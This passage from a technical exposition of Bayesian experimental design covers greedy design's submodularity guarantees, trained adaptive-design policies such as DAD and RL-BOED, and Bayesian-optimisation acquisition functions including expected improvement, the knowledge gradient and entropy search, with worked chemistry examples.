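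| Problem, with two measurements | Best fixed plan (bits) | Greedy with feedback (bits) | Best policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a point on a line with threshold tests | 1.585 | 2 | 2 |
| Find out whether two coins differ | 1 | 0.057 | 1 |
| Dials, label and drawers | 8 | 8 | 19 |

### What greedy choice guarantees

Greedy design is widely used despite these failures, partly because of the guarantee that also covers choosing sensor sites one at a time. The proof is short. Let F(S) be the expected information about θ from a set S of measurements. F has *diminishing returns*, or is *submodular*, if adding a measurement to a set never increases F by more than adding it to any subset of that set.

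Information about θ has this property whenever the outcomes are independent given θ. The gain from adding an outcome y to the set S is then

H[y | outcomes in S] − H[y | θ]

The first term is her uncertainty about y given what she has already seen, which on average cannot increase as she sees more. The second is the noise entropy, which does not depend on S.

Let F* be the information from the best set of k measurements. At any point in a greedy selection, adding all k of those measurements would bring the total information to at least F*. Because returns diminish, at least one of them on its own would close at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. So after k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ F*, which is always less than F*/e. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of F*, and at least 75 per cent for two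 measurements. Nemhauser and Wolsey showed in 1978 that no method with a reasonable running time can guarantee more for submodular functions in general. When returns diminish only slightly, a sharper bound quoted by Huan and colleagues comes close to 100 per cent.

The same reasoning shows that greedy design with feedback collects, on average, at least 63 per cent as much as the best *fixed* plan.

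If measurements differ in price, she can make a second selection by information per unit of cost. The better of the two selections provides at least 32 per cent of the maximum information her budget allows.

The guarantee does not cover the coins because it concerns information about θ, and her target was something else. Given only that the coins differ, their faces are not independent, since one determines the other. Looking at the second coin gives no information about her target before she has seen the first and one bit afterwards, so returns increase. A weaker guarantee, 1 − e^(−γ), holds for functions that are not quite submodular, where γ is the smallest ratio of the gains from measurements taken separately, added up, to their gain together. For the coins γ is zero, which makes this guarantee zero.

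If she had aimed to learn both faces, greedy design would have had her look at both coins, which would have answered the question. Likewise, the chemist would find the good plan if she chose readings for their information about the weight and the offset together. This remedy wastes few measurements when there are few unknowns and most of them matter. In a model with many irrelevant parameters, she may again use her measurements to learn things she doesn't need to know.

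In the drawers example, by contrast, outcomes are independent given θ, so greedy design meets its guarantee against fixed plans and in fact ties with the best one. That guarantee does not extend to the best policy. Golovin and Krause (2011) proved in *Adaptive Submodularity* that greedy design gets at least 63 per cent of the best policy's value when returns diminish after every possible outcome, not just on average. Information gain often lacks this property. Opening drawer 3 gains 2.54 bits at the start but 16 bits once the label has identified drawer 3, and a second weld X-ray is worth more than the first was once the first has shown a line. Greedy design can then fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy. With 1,024 drawers, a file of 1,024 bits and dials worth 11 bits each, greedy design gets 22 bits and the best policy 1,034.

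### Training a policy in advance

Greedy design also requires the experimenter to compute a posterior and search for the next design after each outcome, which can take too long when, for example, a person is answering a survey. Foster and colleagues move all the computation to before the experiment by training a neural network that takes the history of designs and outcomes and returns the next design.

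The network's training objective is the total information from all T measurements:

I_T(π) = E[ log p(h_T | θ, π) − log p(h_T | π) ]

where π is the policy, h_T is the full history of designs and outcomes, and the average runs over θ from the prior and histories simulated under π. The first probability is the product of the likelihoods of the individual outcomes. The second is the average of that product over the prior, which has no formula, so they use the contrastive lower bound. One round of training goes as follows:

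1. Draw a value θ₀ from the prior and run a simulated experiment on it, with the network choosing each design.
2. Draw L other values of θ and compute how probable the whole history is under each of them and under θ₀.
3. Take the log of the ratio between the probability under θ₀ and the average over all L + 1 values.
4. Adjust the network's weights in the direction that increases this number.

No step requires computing a posterior. Since the objective depends only on the total utility of the sequence, the network can learn to take a measurement that has little utility by itself but makes later ones more useful. The order of past results doesn't matter when the outcomes are independent given θ, so the network encodes each pair of design and outcome separately and adds up the encodings.

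They compared the method, called deep adaptive design (DAD), with optimised fixed plans and greedy methods on three simulated tasks. In the first, the experimenter looks for two hidden sources whose signals weaken with distance. In the second, she asks questions such as "£90 today or £100 in a month?" to find out how steeply a person discounts the future. In the third, she chooses when to count infections in an epidemic. The table gives the information in nats and the computing time for all the design decisions in one experiment.

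| Task | Measurements | Fixed plan | Greedy | DAD | Time, greedy | Time, DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | 8.84 | 8.78 | 10.93 | 2.5 hours | 0.05 s |
| Discounting questions | 20 | 2.52 | 4.45 | 5.02 | 25 s | 0.09 s |
| Infection counts | 4 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 32 min | 0.005 s |

DAD is clearly fast, but it is harder to say how much of the extra information comes from planning. In the hidden-source example, greedy design with feedback did no better than a plan without feedback, which suggests a problem with its approximate posteriors. Foster and colleagues give this as one likely reason for DAD's advantage. In the epidemic example, DAD and greedy design differed by about the greedy method's standard error.

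Another test was small enough to compute the greedy design exactly. It has one source on a line, with a Gaussian prior on its position centred on 0, and allows two measurements. Greedy design measures first at 0. That reading shows roughly how far away the source is but not on which side, so the choice of side for the second measurement is a guess. DAD measures first at about −0.4, which leaves the source more likely to be on the right, and then measures there. DAD gained more information in total.

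### Reinforcement learning and later methods

*Reinforcement learning* can train a policy without the continuous designs and differentiable simulator that DAD needs. The policy chooses designs with some randomness and receives a reward after each measurement for the information gained. Training makes the designs that led to high rewards more likely. The best-known version is RL-BOED (Blau et al., 2022).

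*ALINE* (2025) describes a policy trained together with a second output that estimates the posterior. The reward for a measurement is the increase in the log probability that this estimate gives to the true θ, so the method doesn't need a large set of contrastive draws. The experimenter also gets a posterior at every step, which DAD does not provide. In *JADAI*, Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues (2025) also train a policy and a posterior together, but they differentiate through the simulator instead of using reinforcement learning. Their posterior is a diffusion model, which can represent several separate peaks.

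Two tasks have become the standard benchmarks. One is to find a single hidden source in 30 readings. In the other, a simulated person compares two baskets of three goods in each of ten rounds, and the experimenter estimates five numbers that describe their preferences. The scores below are lower bounds on the information gained, in nats.

| Method | Hidden source | Preferences | Training time (hours) |
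|---|---|---|---|
| Random designs | 5.17 | 9.05 | – |
| Greedy, by gradient ascent | 5.25 | 9.40 | – |
| DAD | 7.33 | 10.77 | 7 and 14 |
| RL-BOED | 7.70 | 14.60 | 63 and 67 |
| ALINE | 8.91 | 14.37 | 21 and 13 |
| JADAI | 9.62 | 14.85 | not given |

The trained policies choose a whole sequence of measurements in well under a second, while the greedy method took about 2.5 minutes for the hidden-source problem and 13 minutes for the preference problem. The top scores on the preference problem are close together partly because the bound cannot exceed 16.1 nats with the ten million contrastive draws used there.

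No method performs best in every setting. With two hidden sources and ten readings, DAD reached 7.97 nats and JADAI at most 6.74, but JADAI did better with 20 or 30 readings.

Bracher and colleagues also compare their policy with a recent greedy method on a harder problem, reconstructing an image of a handwritten digit from six measurements that each uncover a small patch. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the greedy method scored 0.826 and their policy 0.968. When both methods uncovered random patches, they scored 0.463 and 0.478, so nearly all of the difference came from the choice of patches.

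Shen and Chen (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Infinite Dimensions*, use reinforcement learning to place sensors that track a spreading contaminant, where the unknown is a whole field instead of a few numbers. Approximating the physics made the computation about 100 times faster than using a detailed simulation. The policy learned to place sensors upstream and beat random placement, which the benchmarks above show is a weak baseline.

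### Refining the policy during the experiment

A trained policy must handle every history that might occur, although each experiment produces only one. In *Step-DAD*, Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) pause the experiment partway through, compute the posterior from the data so far, and continue training the network for the remaining measurements with that posterior in place of the prior. As in the recursion, the best policy for the rest of the experiment depends only on the experimenter's current beliefs, not on how she chose the earlier designs.

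In a search for one source with ten readings, refining the policy after the sixth raised the information from 7.04 to 7.76 nats. With 20 discounting questions, a refinement halfway, using 1 per cent of the original training, raised it from 4.78 to 6.71. The best time to refine was usually at the midpoint or just after it, when there are enough data to say something about θ and enough measurements left to benefit. A clear improvement took about a minute of extra computing, a delay that suits a laboratory better than a live survey. Hedman and colleagues scored each refined policy on only 16 simulated experiments, so small differences mean little.

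Their results on the preference task cast doubt on any simple ranking. Greedy design reached 13.3 nats and DAD only 10.2, the reverse of the order in the table above. Refinement brought DAD up to 13.9, within the error of the greedy score. The two versions of the task can't be the same, since random designs scored 2.5 nats in one and 9.05 in the other. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and whether a trained policy beats a good greedy method depends on the problem and on how well the researchers tuned both.

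### Using what the experimenter already knows

Someone who runs the same experiment on many people learns from each of them, but a policy trained on one prior cannot use that information. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, train a network that also accepts the experimenter's own prior or the data from earlier participants. A filter discards any of this information that is inconsistent with the current participant's answers.

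On the preference task, data from five similar people raised the new network's score from 13.46 to 13.93 nats, and data from five unrelated people lowered it only to 13.14. Policies without such training did badly when the same data were added to their history. RL-BOED fell from 14.34 to 2.56 nats, even though the added data were relevant. However, RL-BOED's score without extra data was higher than the new network's best score with it. The extra data helped mainly early in the experiment, which matters most when each participant can answer only a few questions.

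Psychologists have long used greedy Bayesian methods, such as QUEST+ and Psi-marginal, to measure how a person's responses change with the strength of a stimulus. In simulations, *ALINE* and the network of Zhao and colleagues estimated the threshold and slope of the response curve about as accurately as these methods, and ALINE chose stimuli about ten times faster. For learning how often a person guesses or slips, QUEST+ did worse than ALINE and Psi-marginal, because it chooses stimuli to give information about all the parameters and so uses its trials on the ones that are easiest to learn.

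### Adaptive design outside the benchmarks

All the results so far come from simulations in which the model is exactly right. One physical test used a defect in diamond called a nitrogen-vacancy centre, which glows under laser light and dims when microwaves reach it at its resonant frequency. That frequency shifts with the magnetic field, so finding the frequency where the glow dims measures the field. Dushenko, Ambal and McMichael (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian Experiment Design for Optically Detected Magnetic Resonance of Nitrogen-Vacancy Centers*, let a computer choose each microwave frequency from the readings so far. This was more than ten times faster than the usual procedure of sweeping through a preset range of frequencies.

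A sweep spends most of its time at frequencies away from the dip, so much of that gain comes from concentrating measurements near the dip once the first readings have found it. The comparison does not show how the method would perform against an optimised fixed plan. It also does not show whether planning several measurements ahead would have helped, since the computer chose one setting at a time.

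*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same greedy rule to help language models ask better questions. The model lists candidate answers, proposes several questions, and predicts the reply to each question for each candidate. It then asks the question with the highest expected information gain and drops the candidates that the reply rules out. This worked substantially better than prompting the model to ask questions, both in Twenty Questions and in guessing a user's preferences. Language models stood in for human users in both tests.

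Greedy design works well in Twenty Questions. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit of information, and a question that splits the remaining candidates evenly provides the full bit, so planning ahead gains nothing as long as such questions exist.

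## Bayesian optimisation as an experiment on an unknown function

Bayesian optimisation, the search for the maximum of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, usually relies on greedy design. Suppose a chemist wants the temperature at which a reaction yields the most product. Each run takes a day, she has no formula for the yield, and she has time for perhaps twenty runs. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the typical problem as one with at most about 20 adjustable inputs and a few hundred evaluations, each of which gives the function's value but not its slope.

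Frazier traces Bayesian optimisation to Harold Kushner's work in 1964 and Jonas Močkus's in the 1970s. Engineers adopted it widely after a 1998 paper by Jones, Schonlau and Welch, and machine learning researchers after Snoek and colleagues used it to tune neural networks in 2012.

The problem has the same parts as any other experiment in this framework:

| General problem | Bayesian optimisation | The chemist's case |
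|---|---|---|
| Unknown θ | A whole function f | The yield at every temperature |
| Design ξ | A point x | The temperature of the next run |
| Outcome y | f(x) plus noise | The measured yield |
| Terminal action a | The point finally recommended | The temperature for the factory |
| Loss ℓ(θ, a) | −f(a) | Minus the yield at that temperature |

### Updating beliefs about a function

The chemist needs a prior over functions, and the usual choice is a Gaussian process. She specifies it with a mean m(x) for each point and a covariance k(x, x′) for each pair of points. The covariance is normally larger for points closer together, so a reading at one temperature is informative about nearby temperatures.

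Suppose she has readings y₁ to yₙ at points x₁ to xₙ, with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let K be the matrix of prior covariances between the measured points, and **k**(x) the vector of covariances between x and each of them. Bayes' rule for Gaussian quantities gives the posterior mean and variance at any x:

μₙ(x) = m(x) + **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

sₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

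Here y − m is the list of differences between the readings and their prior means, and I is the identity matrix. Noise appears only in the term σ²I, which is zero for exact readings.

One further reading y at x changes the mean at every other point x′:

μₙ₊₁(x′) = μₙ(x′) + [ cₙ(x′, x) / (sₙ²(x) + σ²) ] (y − μₙ(x))

where cₙ(x′, x) is the posterior covariance between the two points. The last bracket is the surprise in the reading, and the fraction is the share of that surprise that carries over to x′.

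Suppose the chemist measures yield on a scale where her prior has mean 0 and variance 1 at every temperature, and the covariance between two temperatures d degrees apart is e^(−(d/10)²). Yields at temperatures 5 degrees apart then have a correlation of 0.78, and the correlation at 20 degrees apart is 0.02. Her first run, at 150 °C, gives a reading of 1. If readings are exact, her mean at 155 °C rises from 0 to 0.78 and her variance there falls from 1 to 0.39. If the noise has variance 0.25, the mean at 155 °C rises only to 0.62 and the variance falls to 0.51. Even at 150 °C the mean is then 0.8, because she attributes part of the high reading to noise.

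As in any linear Gaussian model, the posterior variance does not depend on the readings. But she still gains by choosing each temperature after seeing the previous result, because her final recommendation depends on the posterior mean.

In practice she will not know that 10 degrees is the right scale for the covariance. Frazier lists three remedies: choosing the scale that makes the readings most probable, putting a prior on the scale and choosing its most probable value given the readings, or averaging the predictions over all plausible scales.

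### The loop

A full run of Bayesian optimisation goes as follows:

1. Choose a Gaussian process prior for f.
2. Measure f at a few starting points spread over the range.
3. Update the posterior, and usually also the scales in the covariance.
4. Find the point x with the highest *acquisition function*, a score computed from the posterior.
5. Measure f at that point and go back to step 3, until the budget runs out.
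6. Recommend a point.

Step 4 is itself an optimisation, but an inexpensive one, because it uses only the model.

A decision-theoretic derivation of the acquisition function starts from step 6. We specify what the chemist may recommend and what she loses by a poor recommendation, then work backwards to the score. Many descriptions instead introduce the acquisition function as a way to balance *exploitation*, which means measuring where the mean is high, against *exploration*, which means measuring where the uncertainty is high. With the derivation, we don't need to add this balance by hand.

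### One formula for the main criteria

Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, carry out this derivation for the best-known acquisition functions. They score a point x by the value of measuring there, which is the expected fall in generalised entropy:

α(x) = H(D) − E_y[ H(D with (x, y) added) ]

Here D is the data so far, and H(D) is the generalised entropy for a loss ℓ and a set 𝒜 of allowed actions. Each familiar acquisition function then follows from a choice of 𝒜 and ℓ:

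| Acquisition function | What she reports at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gradient | Any point a | −f(a) |
| Expected improvement | A point a that she has measured | −f(a) |
| Entropy search | A distribution q for the location x* of the maximum | −log q(x*) |
| Max-value entropy search | A distribution q for the maximum value f* | −log q(f*) |
| Probability of improvement | A measured point a | −1 if f(a) is above a target τ, otherwise 0 |

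By this result, each rule is optimal for a particular problem when one measurement remains. When more than one remains, all the rules are greedy. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that practitioners typically use such one-step rules anyway, because they work well enough and take little computing.

### Recommending any point: the knowledge gradient

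If the chemist may recommend any temperature, measured or not, her best choice is the one with the highest posterior mean, and her expected loss is minus that mean. Substituting this into the formula gives

KG(x) = E_y[ max over x′ of μₙ₊₁(x′) ] − max over x′ of μₙ(x′)

The *knowledge gradient* is therefore the expected rise in the highest point of the mean curve. To compute it by simulation, she draws a possible reading at x from the predictive distribution, updates the mean curve, subtracts the old peak from the new one, and averages this difference over many draws.

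The computation is slow because each simulated reading requires a search for a new peak. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) describes the usual shortcuts of replacing the range of x with a finite list of points or estimating the average and its gradient from random draws.

The knowledge gradient can be calculated exactly for a finite list of points. The updated mean at each point is a straight-line function of the reading, so the new peak for any reading is the height of the highest line there. Sorting the lines by slope helps the experimenter find the readings at which the highest line changes. She can then use Gaussian formulas to calculate the contribution from each interval between those readings and add them up. According to *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025), this takes time that grows as n log n for n points, but on an infinite range the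 knowledge gradient is intractable in all but a few special cases.

### Recommending a measured point: expected improvement

Now suppose she may recommend only a temperature she has already run. With exact readings, her best choice is the one with the highest reading, f_best. If she runs one more experiment at x, the best reading becomes the larger of f_best and f(x), so the expected gain is

EI(x) = E[ max( f(x) − f_best, 0 ) ]

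This is *expected improvement*, the most widely used acquisition function. It has a simple formula. Let Δ = μₙ(x) − f_best and z = Δ/sₙ(x). The improvement is Δ + sₙ(x)Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable, whenever Z is above −z, and otherwise it is zero. Averaging the two parts over that region gives

EI(x) = Δ Φ(z) + sₙ(x) φ(z)

where φ and Φ are the standard Gaussian density and its cumulative probability. (The version printed in Frazier's tutorial is correct only when the mean at x is no higher than f_best.)

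The derivation works only if the set of allowed recommendations grows to include the point just measured. If the set contained only the old points, every measurement would be worth exactly 0, because their values are already known exactly and no reading elsewhere could change which of them is best or how good it is. The formal statement by Neiswanger and colleagues lists only the points measured so far, but their proof uses the enlarged set after the new reading.

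Expected improvement is not purely a value of information, because each measurement also adds a point that the experimenter can recommend. Good's argument about free evidence requires the same actions to be available before and after the experiment. Suppose the best reading is 1 and a candidate C has a predicted value of 1.2 with standard deviation 0.1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.201. If she could recommend C without measuring it, she would already expect 1.2. Measuring it would add only 0.0008, from the rare case in which C turns out worse than 1 and she keeps the earlier point. Nearly all of the 0.201 therefore comes from being allowed to recommend C.

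Frazier considers the restriction reasonable for someone who can take exact readings and strongly dislikes risk. That person could also express the dislike of risk directly in the loss and allow every point.

### Two candidates and four scores

The criteria can disagree even when each candidate's prediction is a single Gaussian. Suppose the chemist is choosing among catalysts instead of temperatures. The best one so far has a yield of 1, known exactly. Catalyst A is a variant of it, with a predicted yield of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Catalyst B is a new material, with a predicted yield of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The yields of A and B are independent.

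The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a candidate beats the target τ. With τ = 1, A's mean is half a standard deviation below the target and B's is one standard deviation below, so the probabilities are Φ(−0.5) = 0.309 for A and Φ(−1) = 0.159 for B. The expected improvement is −0.05 × 0.309 + 0.1 × 0.352 = 0.020 for A and −1 × 0.159 + 1 × 0.242 = 0.083 for B.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
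| Probability of improvement | 0.309 | 0.159 |
| Expected improvement | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| Information about which catalyst is best (nats) | 0.53 | 0.42 |

A is about twice as likely as B to beat the current best, but its average margin when it does is only 0.064, compared with 0.525 for B. The knowledge gradient equals expected improvement here because testing one catalyst gives no information about the other, and neither untested catalyst is currently predicted to be the best.

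Probability of improvement assigns a utility of 1 to a recommendation that beats the threshold τ and 0 to any other. An improvement of 0.001 therefore counts as much as an improvement of 2. This suits someone who has to meet a fixed standard, such as a minimum purity, and gains nothing by exceeding it. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* credits the rule to Kushner.

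People often set τ to the best value so far and raise it after each success. Each new value of τ defines a new decision problem, so no single final loss accounts for the whole sequence of choices. The ranking is also sensitive to τ. B becomes the better candidate if the chemist demands an improvement of at least 0.056, and at τ = 1.1 the probabilities are 0.067 for A and 0.136 for B.

### Where the knowledge gradient and expected improvement part

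In the temperature problem, a run at one temperature also gives information about the yield at nearby temperatures, and the two criteria lead to different choices. The chemist has one exact reading, a yield of 1 at 150 °C, and the prior described above. The table shows the scores for three possible temperatures for the second run.

| Next run | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Knowledge gradient |
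|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 °C | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.092 | 0.27 |
| 156.3 °C | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.160 | 0.24 |
| 190 °C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Expected improvement is highest at 156.3 °C (and at 143.7 °C, by symmetry). The knowledge gradient is higher at 152 °C, because two close readings show which way the yield is rising. If the run at 152 °C gives 1.24, the chemist expects a yield of about 1.38 near 155 °C. If it gives 0.68, the yield is evidently falling on that side, and the model predicts 1.29 at about 146 °C. The knowledge gradient assumes she can recommend that temperature without having run it. A reading of 0.68 adds nothing to expected improvement, because it does not exceed 1.

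Probability of improvement also favours 152 °C in this table, but for a different reason. The yield there is almost certain to be close to 1, so it has nearly an even chance of being slightly higher.

The chemist should follow the knowledge gradient here only if she trusts the model's predictions for temperatures she has not run. Two nearby readings can be so informative because the prior assumes a very smooth curve, and the formula does not allow for that assumption being wrong. Noise would also reduce the advantage of running two close temperatures, because it hides small differences, though the formula allows for this.

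Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient has only a small advantage over expected improvement in the standard problem with exact readings, but a much larger one in other settings, such as a search that can also use a cheap, approximate simulator. A simulated run never produces a measured yield for the real reaction, so expected improvement, applied directly, gives every simulated run a score of 0. The knowledge gradient can give a simulated run a positive score because the run can shift the predictions.

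### Noisy readings

When measurements are noisy, the highest reading may be high only by chance. A common way to adapt expected improvement is to treat the noisy reading y as if it were f(x) and average max(y − f_best, 0), where f_best is now the highest posterior mean among the measured points.

The adapted score can rise when a test becomes noisier. Suppose each new test of catalyst B has a noise variance of 1, while the yield of the current best is still known to be 1. The variance of the reading rises from 1 to 2, so the adapted score rises from 0.083 to 0.200. But the true expected gain falls to 0.025, because after a reading y the chemist's mean for B is only y/2, and she will switch to B only if y is above 2.

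Frazier instead keeps the original decision problem, in which she must recommend a measured point. The score is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean among the measured points, including the new one:

E_y[ max over i ≤ n+1 of μₙ₊₁(xᵢ) ] − max over i ≤ n of μₙ(xᵢ)

For catalyst B this gives the correct 0.025. A noisy reading can also change the means at the old points, so this calculation takes more work than the simple formula, though less than the knowledge gradient. Neiswanger and colleagues use the version with y in place of f(x), so their derivation of expected improvement from the general formula is exact only when readings are noise-free.

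### Reporting where the maximum is: entropy search

The chemist may prefer to end with a statement of what she knows about the maximum. With log loss on her reported distribution for its location x*, the score is the expected information gain about x*:

ES(x) = H[x* | D] − E_y[ H[x* | D, (x, y)] ]

The experimenter's posterior over functions determines the distribution of x*, the location of the maximum, because each possible function has its own maximum. However, the entropy of that distribution has no exact formula.

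Because mutual information is symmetric, she can swap the roles of x* and y:

ES(x) = H[y | D] − E_{x*}[ H[y | D, x*] ]

The first term is the entropy of a Gaussian, which has a formula. *Predictive entropy search* uses this form. It draws possible locations of the maximum from the posterior and approximates how certain the reading at x would be if each were correct. The two forms are equal in principle, but Frazier notes that their approximations lead to different choices in practice. *Max-value entropy search* replaces x* with the maximum value f*, which is a single number however many settings the experiment has, so the calculation is easier.

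The last row of the catalyst table shows how this loss changes the ranking. If the three catalysts are the only options, the current best has probability 0.58 of being the best, A has 0.26 and B has 0.15, so the entropy is 0.95 nats. An exact test of A reduces the entropy by 0.53 nats on average and a test of B by 0.42, so entropy search tests A. Whether A beats the current best is less certain than whether B does, and the log loss ignores the size of the difference in yield.

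This indifference can waste measurements. Suppose a fourth catalyst has a predicted yield of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Compared only with the current best, it has an even chance of being better, so testing it would provide 0.69 nats, the maximum for a question with two answers, but the expected improvement would be only 0.0004. Entropy search suits a scientist who wants to know where the maximum is, but a chemist who wants a high yield in the factory should use a loss measured in yield.

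*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a survey of laboratories that choose and run their own experiments, finds that materials research has used the entropy criteria mainly for purposes other than finding a single maximum, such as learning which designs satisfy a constraint.

### Deriving a new criterion

The general formula also produces rules for problems that have no standard acquisition function. Neiswanger and colleagues give the example of a scientist who makes k final guesses and receives the value of the best one. The action is a list of k points, and the loss is

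ℓ(f, a) = −max( f(a₁), …, f(aₖ) )

Suppose the chemist can send two catalysts to a pilot plant and keep whichever does better there. Without further tests, she would send the current best and B, for an expected yield of 1.083. If she tests A, she will send B together with the better of A and the current best. If she tests B, she will send A together with the better of B and the current best. Either way she ends up with the best of the three, for an expected yield of 1.100, so either test is worth 0.017.

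With one guess, a test of B is worth four times as much as a test of A. With two, the tests are worth the same, because she can include the other catalyst among her guesses without testing it. With three, she can send every catalyst, so testing has no value. Expected improvement would lead her to test B in every case.

When there are many related options, the best second guess should have a high mean and a low correlation with the first, so it is likely to do well when the first one fails. The criterion therefore assigns some measurements to the runners-up.

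Neiswanger and colleagues also derive rules for finding several good points that are far apart, for mapping where a function exceeds each of several thresholds, and for finding points whose values match a given list. On a test function with several peaks, their rule for finding five good, separate points took measurements around five peaks, while the knowledge gradient took most of its measurements around the highest. In a task with US vaccination rates, they looked for five places with rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent.

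Their rules did better than general-purpose ones on these tasks. This was expected, since they judged several of the tasks by the same loss that their method minimises and the other methods had different aims, but it confirms that the choice of loss matters in practice. Choosing a point took 6.9 seconds on average, against 6.6 for the knowledge gradient and 0.5 for expected improvement. Their method uses gradients to search for the next measurement and the best final actions at the same time, which requires a loss that varies smoothly with the action.

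### When every reading counts as reward

So far the chemist has cared only about her final recommendation, so a poor yield along the way cost her only the price of the run. If she sells the product of every run, each yield is also part of her reward. This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler must decide which machine to play while learning how much each pays. A clinical trial is similar if the doctors care about the patients in the trial as well as future patients.

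There is now no terminal action, and the utility is the sum of all the values obtained. The general formula for expected utility still applies because it lets the utility depend on the outcomes. But a one-step calculation no longer includes the value of information. With one run left, the best choice is the option with the highest mean, however uncertain the others are. Information is valuable only because it improves later runs, so the best choice can depend on how many runs are left.

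In the catalyst example, if readings are exact, the chemist can use the current best catalyst and receive 1 every time. If she tries A once, she expects to lose 0.05 on that run, but she can then use the better of the two, which gains an average of 0.020 per run. Trying A is therefore better if at least three more runs follow. If she tries B, she expects to lose 1 on the first run and gain 0.083 on each later one, so trying B is better only if at least 13 more runs follow.

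In the original problem, where only the final recommendation counts, she would have tested B even with a single run left, and she would never have repeated an exact reading. In the bandit problem, repeating the best option is often right. Someone who sells the product of every run but uses an acquisition function designed for a final recommendation will therefore explore too much when few runs remain.

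An exact plan requires the same backward recursion as sequential design, so people generally use simpler rules. For example, upper-confidence-bound rules choose the point with the highest plausible value, and Thompson sampling draws a random function from the posterior and measures at its peak.

### Expected improvement as an approximation to entropy search

In the general formula, expected improvement and max-value entropy search have different terminal actions and different losses. Cheng, Papenmeier and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Entropy Search and Expected Improvement in Bayesian Optimization*, found a closer connection. They apply the variational lower bound on information gain to the maximum value f*, with q as the approximate posterior:

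information about f* ≥ H[f* | D] + E[ log q(f* | y) ]

With exact readings, f* cannot be lower than the best reading after the next measurement. Call that reading M = max(y, f_best). Suppose the experimenter restricts q to exponential distributions that start at M, so that the density falls steadily from there at a rate λ:

log q(f* | y) = log λ − λ(f* − M)

Averaged over the possible readings and maxima, this becomes

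log λ − λE[f*] + λE[M]

The average of f* under current beliefs is the same whichever point she measures next, so the only term that depends on x is E[M], which equals f_best plus the expected improvement. The bound is therefore highest at the point with the highest expected improvement, for every positive λ.

The best λ is 1/(E[f*] − E[M]), which makes the bound H[f* | D] − 1 − ln(E[f*] − E[M]), in nats. Maximising this bound means minimising the expected gap between the true maximum and the best reading.

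Cheng and colleagues describe expected improvement as a special case of max-value entropy search, but "approximation" would be more accurate. An exponential density is highest at M and falls from there, whereas in their example the true density of f* rises to a peak above M before falling. The bound is therefore loose, and the two criteria can still choose different points. The theorem also requires noise-free measurements, and they leave the extension to noisy ones as an open problem.

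Cheng and colleagues then replace the exponential with a Gamma distribution, which can have a peak away from M. Setting its shape parameter k to 1 gives the exponential and hence expected improvement. Other values of k add the term (k − 1)E[log(f* − M)] to the criterion. When k is above 1, this term favours points that leave a larger gap between f* and M, and they suggest that it may push the choice away from the point that expected improvement recommends. They have no settled interpretation of the full expression. Their algorithm includes a penalty that keeps k close to 1, so in practice the method stays fairly close to expected improvement.

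Experiments compared the new criterion, VES-Gamma, with expected improvement and max-value entropy search on problems with exact readings, repeating each run ten times. On functions with 100 inputs drawn from the model itself, VES-Gamma did much better than both, except on the smoothest functions, where it tied with expected improvement. On four practical problems, VES-Gamma was clearly best at tuning a classifier with 388 settings and about level with expected improvement on the other three. Max-value entropy search did best on one of those three, planning a rover's path. VES-Gamma took about 11 seconds to choose each point, compared with 1.6 for expected improvement and 1.1 for max-value entropy search, a small difference when one evaluation takes hours.

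## Where Bayesian optimisation departs from the framework, and how well it works

Rainforth and colleagues count Bayesian optimisation as a kind of adaptive design. Huan and colleagues call the two "essentially different", because Bayesian optimisation is used to maximise a function rather than to predict its values.

The difference that Huan and colleagues have in mind affects which measurement comes next. Suppose the chemist's first run, at 150 °C, gave a yield of 1. If she wants to learn the whole yield curve, she maximises information gain by measuring next where the variance is highest, which is well away from 150 °C. She would measure there even if the first yield had been −1, because the variance does not depend on the readings. If she wants the highest yield, she can maximise expected improvement instead, which means measuring at 156.3 °C after a yield of 1 and far from 150 °C only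 after a yield of −1. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, also object that using information gain for optimisation wastes measurements on places where the maximum cannot be.

But the two designs come from the same calculation with different utilities. Huan and colleagues themselves write the general design criterion as an expected utility and allow any utility function. Rainforth and colleagues apply the name Bayesian experimental design to any method that maximises an expected utility computed from the posterior. Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient fit both definitions, as the derivation by Neiswanger and colleagues shows. Entropy search qualifies even if design has to mean learning, because it maximises information about where the maximum is. The survey by Huan and colleagues covers designs chosen to predict one quantity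 that depends on the parameters, and the location of a maximum is such a quantity. Their distinction therefore holds only if experimental design means learning the parameters or the whole function.

Bayesian optimisation departs from the framework in two ways. Some of its most popular rules do not maximise an expected utility, and those that do usually account for only the next run, although the chemist may have twenty runs to make.

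### Upper confidence bounds and regret

An *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB, measures at the point with the highest value of

μ(x) + √β s(x)

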